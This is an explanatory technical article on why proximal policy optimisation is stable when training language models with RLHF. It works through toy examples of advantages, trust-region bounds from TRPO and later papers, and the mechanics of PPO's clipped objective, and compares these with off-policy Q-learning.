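# Why PPO is stable for training language models, and how it compares with off-policy value methods

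## Language generation as a decision problem, and two ways to learn from reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result with a numerical reward, and adjusting it to make high-scoring actions more likely. Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017, and OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five, which mastered the video game Dota 2. PPO later became the standard algorithm in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for making language models follow instructions. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that might come next.

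PPO has a reputation for stability, meaning that reward tends to climb without sudden collapses between updates. The usual explanation is that PPO learns from samples produced by a nearly current version of the model and limits how far each update moves the model. Researchers often compare it with Q-learning, an older family of methods that estimate how valuable each action is and can reuse old data. Judging the explanation requires separating the effect of the data's age from the effect of what the method learns from the data, because the two usually change together.

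*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the RLHF pipeline that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers from human contractors on about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each output a single score predicting how much people would prefer it. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model generated responses to 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores. RLHF usually also subtracts from the score a penalty for departing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model saved before this stage. Human evaluators preferred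 the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

To use reinforcement learning on text, we first have to define the states, actions and rewards. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the token-level definition. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token, from a fixed vocabulary. Appending that token to the text gives the new state, and the episode ends at a special end-of-sequence token. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights, gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, this is the next-token distribution.

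This environment is unusually simple because appending "Paris" to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence, whereas a robot arm that pushes a cup may get a different result each time. Nearly all the randomness comes from sampling the tokens. The reward is less convenient because a reward model scores only complete responses. Its score arrives at the final token, and every earlier token carries only the penalty for departing from the reference model (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*).

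One can also treat the whole response as one action. The state is then the prompt alone, the policy is a distribution over complete responses, and the episode ends after one step, when the model receives its reward. Researchers call this one-step problem a contextual bandit. The possible responses are too numerous to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ different three-token responses. But the model can still compute the probability of any one response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

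For RLHF, the token-level and response-level views describe the same objective. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. RLHF sets $\gamma = 1$ because, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward scores the response as a whole, and discounting would shrink the contribution of the early tokens with no principled justification. Brown and colleagues point out that with $\gamma = 1$, the token-by-token penalties add up in expectation to the penalty on the complete response, so both views assign the same total. The views differ in how a method divides the credit for that total among the tokens, which takes four more definitions to explain.

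### Return, value and advantage

The return $G_t$ is the sum of all rewards from step $t$ to the end of the response. Three averages follow from it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a],$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return when the policy $\pi$ continues from state $s$. The action value, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in that state and then continuing with $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same state.

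As an invented example, suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model always stops after three tokens. It starts with "It" half the time and "Perhaps" the other half. The next token after "It" is always "is", followed by "Canberra" with probability 0.6 or "Sydney" with probability 0.4. "It is Canberra" earns a reward of 1 at the end, and "It is Sydney" earns 0. Responses that begin with "Perhaps" earn 0.2 on average.

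The values are easiest to work out from the end. In the state "It is", the average return is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$. The state "It" leads to "It is" with certainty, so its value is also 0.6. At the prompt, the value is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. If the model happens to generate "It is Canberra", the quantities at each step are:

| Token | Probability | Return | Value of the state before it | Action value | Advantage |
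|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| is | 1.0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

The return is 1 in every row, but the advantages differ. The advantage of "is" is 0 because the model had no alternative. If the last token had been "Sydney", its action value would have been 0 and its advantage −0.6.

The three advantages add up to 0.6, which is the return (1) minus the value of the prompt (0.4). This is the advantage of the whole response, and a response-level method applies it to every token. For "It is Sydney" the same calculation gives −0.4, so "It" receives a negative signal although its own advantage is +0.2. The error cancels over many samples, because "It" receives 0.6 in 60% of cases and −0.4 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.2. Response-level credit is therefore correct on average but noisy in any single sample. Token-level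 credit can be less noisy, but it requires the state values, which are unknown for a real language model. PPO estimates them with a critic, a second network trained to predict expected future reward. An inaccurate critic can replace the noise with systematic error.

Researchers disagree about whether that trade is worth making. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that it is not. Partial responses earn no true reward, and a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so they expect the noise to be manageable. In their experiments with Llama and Pythia models, on dialogue and summarisation data, the most basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its output. The choice of view may not explain the whole gap, since the simpler method also drops PPO's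 limit on updates and its way of estimating advantages. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) favours the token-level view, objecting that a policy over whole sentences ignores how language models generate text token by token. It replaces the single score with rewards for individual tokens. Common RLHF practice mixes the two views. Developers fit the reward model as if the response were one action, then run PPO, critic included, token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues call a contradiction.

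### The policy-gradient estimator

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which change the weights $\theta$ directly so as to raise the expected return. Write $\tau$ for a complete response, $R(\tau)$ for its total reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the model generates it. Leaving aside the reference-model penalty, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

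The reward of a given text does not depend on the weights, so the gradient acts only on $p_\theta(\tau)$. The sum still runs over an astronomical number of responses. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ gets round this by turning the sum into an average over samples:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

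The second step holds because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

This estimator is correct and very noisy. Two substitutions reduce the noise without changing the average. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the return $G_t$ can replace $R(\tau)$. One may also subtract any baseline $b(s_t)$ that does not depend on the token chosen, because its average contribution is zero:

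$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

With the state value as the baseline, and since the return after a given token averages to its action value, the result is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

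The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. The advantage sets the sign and size of the move. In the toy example, an update makes "Canberra" more likely, makes "Sydney" less likely when the model samples it, and leaves "is" unchanged. According to Lambert, weighting by the advantage gives the lowest variance in theory, if the advantage can be computed accurately.

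The subscript $\tau \sim p_\theta$ means that the samples must come from the current policy, the one whose weights are about to change. This matters a great deal for PPO's stability. Samples from an older policy contain each text in the wrong proportions, and their continuations are the ones the older policy would choose. Suppose an earlier version of the toy model wrote "Canberra" after "It is" only 10% of the time and was otherwise identical. In its samples, responses that begin with "It" have an average reward of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for "Perhaps". The value of the prompt is then 0.15 and the advantage of "It" is −0.05. These estimates are correct for the earlier version, but the advantage of "It" for the current model is +0.2, so an update from the old samples would wrongly make "It" less likely.

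A partial remedy is to reweight each sampled token by its probability ratio, the current policy's probability of the token divided by the older policy's. PPO uses this ratio, along with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to push it far from 1. But in the example, both policies give "It" a probability of 0.5, so its ratio is 1 and the sign stays wrong. Correcting the sign would require the ratios of the later tokens as well, or new samples.

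Training is on-policy if the samples come from the current policy, nearly on-policy if they come from a version a few updates old, and off-policy if they come from a clearly different policy. The policy that generated the samples is called the behaviour policy.

### Learning action values instead

The other route does not adjust a policy by its gradient at all. A value-based method trains a network to estimate action values and then prefers the actions with the highest estimates. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the greedy version in one formula:

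$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s, a').$$

In the toy example, "Canberra" has an action value of 1 and "Sydney" has 0, so after "It is" the greedy policy always outputs "Canberra". Softer versions of this policy sample actions at random, giving higher-valued actions higher probabilities.

Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, can learn from old data because, as *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) explains, its training target does not depend on how the experience was generated. The method estimates an action's value assuming the best available actions follow, regardless of what followed in the sample. "It" is therefore worth 1, since "is" and "Canberra" can follow, whether the behaviour policy wrote "Canberra" 60% of the time or 10%. The policy gradient went wrong because it did depend on that frequency. Q-learning, however, has to use its own network's estimate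 of later value, because the best continuation is usually unknown. This practice, called bootstrapping, lets errors in the estimates feed back into training.

### Data age and learning target as separate choices

Introductions to the field often treat the two choices as one. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a 2018 guide to the kinds of reinforcement learning algorithm, says that researchers almost always run policy optimisation on-policy and Q-learning off-policy. It also says that policy optimisation is stable because it directly optimises what one wants, and that Q-learning needs fewer samples because it reuses data. This is a fair description of common practice, but it does not fully explain stability. PPO and deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network) differ both in the age of their data and in what they learn, so if a deep Q-learning run collapses where PPO does not, the comparison alone cannot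 show which difference caused the collapse.

Methods exist for all four combinations. Replay, in the table, means training on a store of past experience.

| | Policy-based | Value-based |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | PPO | On-policy Q-learning |
| Old data | Replay-based policy gradients | Deep Q-learning with replay |

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proposes PQN, which belongs in the upper right. PQN trains a Q-network on data as they arrive from many parallel copies of the environment. It uses neither a large replay store nor a target network, the delayed copy of the Q-network that deep Q-learning normally needs to keep training steady. It was competitive with a version of PPO on Craftax, an open-ended benchmark task. Fresh data may have helped, but Gallici and colleagues also added layer normalisation, which rescales the activity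 inside the network, and they prove that this has a stabilising effect of its own. They also dispute PPO's reputation, calling it "far from stable and simple". For language models, Brown and colleagues fit action values to samples from the current policy and show that their updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO.

Gallici and colleagues use "off-policy" in its textbook sense. They describe Q-learning as inherently off-policy, even when the data are new, because the exploratory policy that collects the samples differs from the optimal policy whose values the network is learning. The table classifies methods only by the age of their data, and by that measure PQN is on-policy.

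An example in the lower left is Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, which Lambert describes as a policy-gradient method that stays stable on old samples by capping the probability ratios of low-reward responses. DDPG and soft actor-critic, which can also train on stored data, fit the column less neatly because each learns both a policy and a Q-function. Murphy classifies them as policy-based methods, while OpenAI places them between policy optimisation and Q-learning.

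PPO fits the top row only approximately. Lambert notes that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of samples before collecting another. At the first step, the samples come from the current policy. By the fourth, their staleness is three, meaning the policy has been updated three times since it generated them.

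## Why a policy should change only a little at each update

Each gradient step PPO takes on a batch moves the policy further from the one that generated the responses. A small difference does little harm, but a large one can make the training signal point in the wrong direction, as it did for "It" in the Australian example. To work out how far the policy can safely move, researchers start from an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies.

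### The exact gain and its approximation

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, take this formula, the performance-difference identity, from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$. Without discounting, the identity is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

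The new policy's gain over the old one is the expected sum of the old policy's advantages along the responses that the new policy generates. This gain therefore depends on which states the new policy visits.

The proof uses the fact that, as in the Australian example, the advantages along a response add up to its total reward minus the value of the prompt, because the values of the states in between cancel. Averaged over the new policy's responses, the total reward is $J(\pi_{\text{new}})$, and the value of the prompt is $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$.

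In that example, the old policy's expected return is 0.4. Suppose an update raises the probability of "It" from 0.5 to 0.8 and that of "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.9. The new return is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$, a gain of 0.36. The policy changed in only two states:

| State | Expected advantage of the new policy's token | Old policy's chance of reaching the state | New policy's chance |
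|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| "It is" | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The identity gives $0.12 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.36$, as it should.

The last column is the problem because a training run has samples only from the old policy, and every gradient step produces another new policy that would need its own samples. Reweighting the old samples by the product of the probability ratios of all the tokens up to each state would be right on average, but far too noisy for long texts. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few responses would outweigh the rest.

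The usual solution is to accept the old policy's column in place of the new one. This gives the surrogate objective:

$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The ratio corrects for how often the new policy chooses each token in a given state, but nothing in the surrogate corrects for how often the policy reaches that state. In the example, the surrogate predicts a gain of $0.12 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.27$ instead of 0.36.

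The error of 0.09 is the product of the 0.3 increase in the probability of "It is" and the new policy's expected advantage there, which is 0.30. Both factors shrink with the update. If we halve the update, so that the probabilities rise to 0.65 and 0.75, the predicted gain halves to 0.135 while the error falls to a quarter, 0.0225. For small enough steps, the error is negligible. At the old policy, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return, so the first gradient step on a batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step.

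For large steps, the surrogate can even get the sign of the change in return wrong. Suppose an update makes the model always start with "It" but cuts the probability of "Canberra" to 0.3. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.05, because it gives the damage at "It is" only half its true weight, but the return actually falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Updates that help in one state and hurt in another are normal. Schulman and colleagues note that estimation and approximation errors typically make it unavoidable that some states have a negative expected advantage.

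### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford wanted an update guaranteed to improve the policy. They criticized greedy policy iteration, which estimates the action values of the current policy and then switches, in every state, to the action with the highest estimate. This always works when the values are exact, but it can fail badly when they are approximate, because a tiny error can flip the choice between two nearly equal actions and so change the policy completely in that state.

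The known guarantee for the greedy switch is only that performance falls by at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, where $e$ is the maximum error in the value estimates and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and values range from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.98, which is larger than the whole range.

Conservative policy iteration goes only part of the way towards the greedy policy $\pi'$:

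$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

At each step the agent follows the old policy with probability $1-\alpha$ and the greedy one with probability $\alpha$. The greedy policy then only needs a positive average advantage $\mathbb{A}$ over the states that the old policy visits, rather than having to be better in every state. Kakade and Langford prove that the change in performance includes a gain proportional to $\alpha$ and a penalty that is proportional to $\alpha^2$ for small $\alpha$, so a small enough $\alpha$ always improves the policy. With rewards between 0 and $R$, setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees an improvement of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$.

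The steps that guarantee improvement are tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and a fairly large average advantage of 0.1, the formula gives a mixing weight of 0.00025 and a guaranteed improvement of 0.00125.

Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks because a mixture of two networks is generally not a single network of the same kind, so each update would add another network to store and run. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that the method still has no version for function approximators such as neural networks that keeps its step-by-step guarantee. But the reasoning behind the method does not depend on mixtures. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, one policy's action values are a good guide to another policy's performance if the two visit similar states, and similar policies do.

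### The bound in Trust Region Policy Optimization

Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any pair of policies that choose actions at random. Their bound is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\max}^2.$$

Here $J$ and $L$ are the discounted versions of the return and the surrogate, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state under the old policy. $D_{\max}$, which replaces the mixing weight, is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, which equals the probability mass that has moved. When "Canberra" rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and "Sydney" falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the total variation is 0.3. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter, about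 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The square comes from multiplying two changes, as in the toy example. If the total variation between the two policies is at most $D$ in every state, they can sample from shared random numbers in a way that makes them pick the same token with probability at least $1-D$. Until they first disagree, they are in identical states, and the surrogate accounts for that first disagreement correctly. An error at step $t$ therefore requires a disagreement at an earlier step and another at step $t$. The chance of an earlier disagreement is at most about $tD$, and the chance of a new one is at most $D$, so the error at that step is at most proportional to $tD^2$. Summing this over the discounted future gives a bound proportional to $D^2/(1-\gamma)^2$.

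The bound yields a procedure that never makes the policy worse if the advantages are exact. If the policy does not change, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals the current return. Any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value must therefore have a higher true return, so if every update maximises the right-hand side, the return never falls.

The distance in the bound is between the policy that generated the samples and the policy after the update. Old samples and large updates both increase it, and the penalty for a given distance is the same whichever caused it. PPO's stability is usually explained by its fresh samples and its small updates, and the bound shows how the two are related. Fresh samples leave more room for the next update, and small updates keep the samples fresh for longer. The reference-model penalty in RLHF neither keeps samples fresh nor limits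 the size of each update, because it measures distance from a frozen model that may be thousands of updates old.

### From a penalty to a KL constraint

Schulman and colleagues did not train with this penalty because it leads to "prohibitively small steps". With $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies $D_{\max}^2$ by $39{,}600\,A_{\max}$. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, changes the problem in three ways.

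The first change replaces total variation with KL divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$. The square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, so the bound still holds. Next, TRPO replaces the penalty with a hard limit. It maximises the surrogate among policies whose KL divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$. These policies form the trust region. Finally, TRPO applies the limit to the average divergence over the sampled states, because checking every possible state is infeasible. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) also notes that the maximum over states in the original bound cannot be estimated efficiently from samples.

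The last two changes give up the guarantee of improvement. TRPO's experiments on simulated robots used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Even if the KL divergence were at most 0.01 in every state, the penalty in the KL version of the bound would be $396\,A_{\max}$. By the performance-difference identity, no update can gain more than $A_{\max}/(1-\gamma) = 100\,A_{\max}$, so the bound is true but useless at these settings.

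Achiam, Held and colleagues later proved a bound in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that uses the average divergence, which is the quantity TRPO actually limits. It caps the loss from a single TRPO update at $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. This bound fits the algorithm better, but with TRPO's settings it comes to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, which is weaker than the limit of $100\,\epsilon$ that already follows from the identity.

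The guarantees weaken further in practice because TRPO's theory assumes exact advantages, while training uses estimates from sampled returns or a critic. Achiam shows that the bound still holds with estimates if the penalty on policy change grows with the largest estimation error, so a poor critic is another reason to take small steps.

Enforcing the constraint also takes extra computation. To find the best direction within a KL limit, TRPO needs the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to each pair of weights. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, the size of the smaller InstructGPT, this matrix would have about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ entries. TRPO avoids building this matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Schulman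 and colleagues used ten products per update, which would take over 90% of the computing time if each used all the data. They computed the products on a tenth of the data instead, so all ten together took about as much computation as one gradient.

TRPO then scales the step to the KL limit and runs a line search, which shrinks the step until the surrogate objective improves and the constraint holds. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance". These failures are more direct evidence for limiting updates than the theorem is.

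A fixed KL limit also worked better than a fixed penalty in the experiments. TRPO solved all four control problems, including robot hopping and walking, in results averaged over five runs per task. The natural policy gradient, which differs mainly in using a fixed penalty coefficient, solved the two easier problems but never learned to hop or walk forwards. The policies were small, with at most 8,206 weights on the robot tasks. This comparison was between two ways of limiting updates, so it does not show how a method with no limit would have performed.

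### Bounds for language models

TRPO's bound does not even apply to RLHF as it stands. RLHF uses $\gamma = 1$, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens with a single reward at the end. (They quote TRPO's bound with a constant of 2 where the original has 4, but their own derivation does not rely on it.) Their surrogate for the gain is

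$$L' = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y) \sum_t (r_t - 1)\Big],$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward of response $y$ and $r_t$ is the probability ratio of its $t$-th token. Let $\xi$ be the largest absolute reward and $D$ the largest total variation at any token. The true gain is then at least as large as both

$$L' - 2\xi T(T-1) D^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L' - 4\xi \bar{D},$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the total variation summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over the old policy's responses.

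Both penalties come from the same expression for the error. For each token, the error contains the change in that token's probability multiplied by the change in the probability of all the text after it. The first factor, $|r_t - 1|$, averages to twice the total variation at that token, which is at most $2D$. The second factor averages to twice the total variation between the two policies' distributions over the remaining text. Differences at single tokens can add up over the remaining $T-t$ tokens, so the second factor is at most $2(T-t)D$. Multiplying the two bounds and summing over all the tokens gives the first penalty, $4\xi D^2 \times T(T-1)/2$. Total variation can never exceed 1, so for the second penalty Qi and colleagues bound the second factor by 2, however long the remaining text is.

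The $T-t$ in this argument means that early tokens matter most. In a 1,000-token response, roughly the first 29% of tokens account for half of the first penalty. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this asymmetry in a training method that sets tight limits at the start of a response and relaxes them towards the end. The method also limits the accumulated change across the preceding tokens, since many small changes can add up.

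### A response of 1,000 tokens

Suppose that responses are 1,000 tokens long, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an update changes the policy by a total variation of 0.001 at every token. Only a thousandth of the probability mass moves each time. The two penalties are

$$2 \times 1 \times 1000 \times 999 \times 0.001^2 \approx 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4 \times 1 \times 1000 \times 0.001 = 4.$$

The reward is always between 0 and 1, so no policy can improve by more than 1. Both bounds therefore allow a complete collapse even after an update that looks very cautious. The penalties are larger for longer responses, reaching about 200 and 40 at 10,000 tokens with the same change per token.

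With a small enough step, the first bound can guarantee an improvement. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the surrogate gain is at most $TD$, which exceeds the penalty only if $D$ is below about 0.0005. Even that threshold assumes the most favourable case, in which every shift of probability goes towards a response with the full reward. The second bound can limit the loss but cannot guarantee an improvement at any step size. Each token contributes at most $\xi$ times the average of $|r_t - 1|$ to the surrogate gain, so the gain is at most $2\xi\bar{D}$, while the penalty is $4\xi\bar{D}$.

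The bounds are this pessimistic because they cover the worst case, in which every change in wording lowers the reward as much as any change could. Most changes of a word or a comma barely affect the reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also find the classical bounds vacuous for long responses, since the penalty grows with the square of the length. They derive tighter bounds and claim the first non-vacuous guarantee of steady improvement for long responses. To get this guarantee, their method excludes an entire response from training if it violates the trust region, which leaves less data to train on. They argue that PPO's clipping cannot provide the same guarantee, because it treats each token separately while their bounds depend on the largest divergence anywhere in the response.

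The limits used in practice are far above the range that the older bounds cover. Even Qi and colleagues' proposed alternative to clipping uses total-variation thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2 per token. Most tokens move far less than that, but if $D$ did reach 0.15 in a 1,000-token response, the first penalty would be about 45,000. The mathematics gives a sound reason to take small steps, since the surrogate's error shrinks faster than its predicted gain as the steps get smaller. But it does not guarantee that steps of the size used in practice will improve a language model, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

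## How PPO's clipped objective limits an update

TRPO keeps each update within a KL limit, but enforcing the limit takes a line search and extra computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to get similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective so that moving a token's probability far from its old value brings no further gain.

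### The objective and the training loop

Write $r_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability ratio of a sampled token and $\hat{A}_t$ for the estimate of its advantage. The clipped objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \bar{r}_t \hat{A}_t)\big].$$

The first term inside the minimum comes from TRPO's surrogate objective. The second uses the clipped ratio $\bar{r}_t$, which equals $r_t$ when $r_t$ is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise equals the nearer endpoint. $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2, so the interval is 0.8 to 1.2.

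Training repeats the following loop:

1. The current policy generates a batch of samples. For a language model, these are responses to a set of prompts. The software stores the probability of each token.
2. The critic predicts the value of each state, and the software combines the predictions with the rewards to estimate the advantages.
3. The optimiser makes several passes over the batch, called epochs. It splits the batch into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each.
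4. The updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the loop starts again with new samples.

During the third step, the old probabilities and the advantages stay fixed, so the ratios drift away from 1 as gradient steps change the policy. The critic trains on the same batch by reducing its squared prediction error. Some versions also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied choices.

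The ordinary policy gradient takes only one step per batch, which wastes samples. Schulman and colleagues report that taking more steps on the same batch without any limit often led to "destructively large policy updates". Clipping is meant to make the extra steps safe.

In the Australian example, the old policy follows "It is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the samples of "Sydney" stop contributing to the update once its probability falls to 0.32, which puts "Canberra" at 0.68. The samples of "Canberra" keep raising its probability until it reaches 0.72. If the policy stops there, the ceiling for the next batch is $1.2 \times 0.72 = 0.864$. Clipping therefore limits how far the policy moves on each batch, but not how far it can move over a whole training run.

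### Four cases

The effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage as well as on the ratio. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an advantage of +1 or −1 and a ratio of 1.5 or 0.5, the terms are:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the ratio |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the ratio |
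| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first and last rows, the policy has already moved far in the right direction. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so its gradient is zero. In the middle rows, the policy has moved in the wrong direction, making a good token less likely or a bad one more likely. The minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient pushes the ratio back towards 1.

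Because all tokens share the same weights, a step that moves one token's ratio the right way can move another's the wrong way. If the objective used only the clipped term, all four gradients would be zero, and a token whose ratio had moved the wrong way would get no correction from its own samples. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum, and training failed on all of their simulated robot tasks.

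However, the corrective gradients scale with the ratio, because the gradient of the ratio is $r_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. If a token with positive advantage has fallen to 1% of its old probability, the gradient that raises its probability has about 1% of the weight it would have had at the start.

Taking the minimum also gives the objective a peak. As the policy moves further in one direction, gains stop growing at the edge of the clipping interval, while losses still count in full. Schulman and colleagues plotted the objective along the direction of PPO's first update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that it peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy.

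### What clipping leaves unrestricted

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because every ratio is still 1. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the steepness of the surrogate objective therefore determines the size of this step, which can move the policy arbitrarily far. With one step per batch, clipping never takes effect, and PPO is an ordinary policy-gradient method. Language models are commonly trained with one to four steps per batch, so clipping can affect at most three of them. The robot experiments typically make ten passes over each batch, with many steps in each pass.

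Ratios normally start at 1, but *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that some differ from 1 before the first update if the old probabilities come from the sampling software. This happens because the sampling and training software compute different probabilities from the same weights, a problem called the training-inference mismatch.

On later steps, a ratio can jump from 1.1 to 1.5 in one go, because clipping does not control the length of a step. If the jump was in the direction of the advantage, the token's own gradient is then zero and nothing in its term pulls the ratio back. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, blame this lack of a corrective gradient for PPO's failure to stay near the old policy. They replace the clipped term with

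$$r_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}(r_t - 1)^2,$$

which peaks exactly at the edge of the interval, at $1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage and $1-\epsilon$ for a negative one. Beyond the peak, the gradient points back.

Other samples can also push a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens, for small enough steps, whenever following the gradient of the whole batch would move the ratio further in that direction. In a count of over a million samples, they found this condition in 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum can add to the problem because they keep moving in the direction of earlier gradients.

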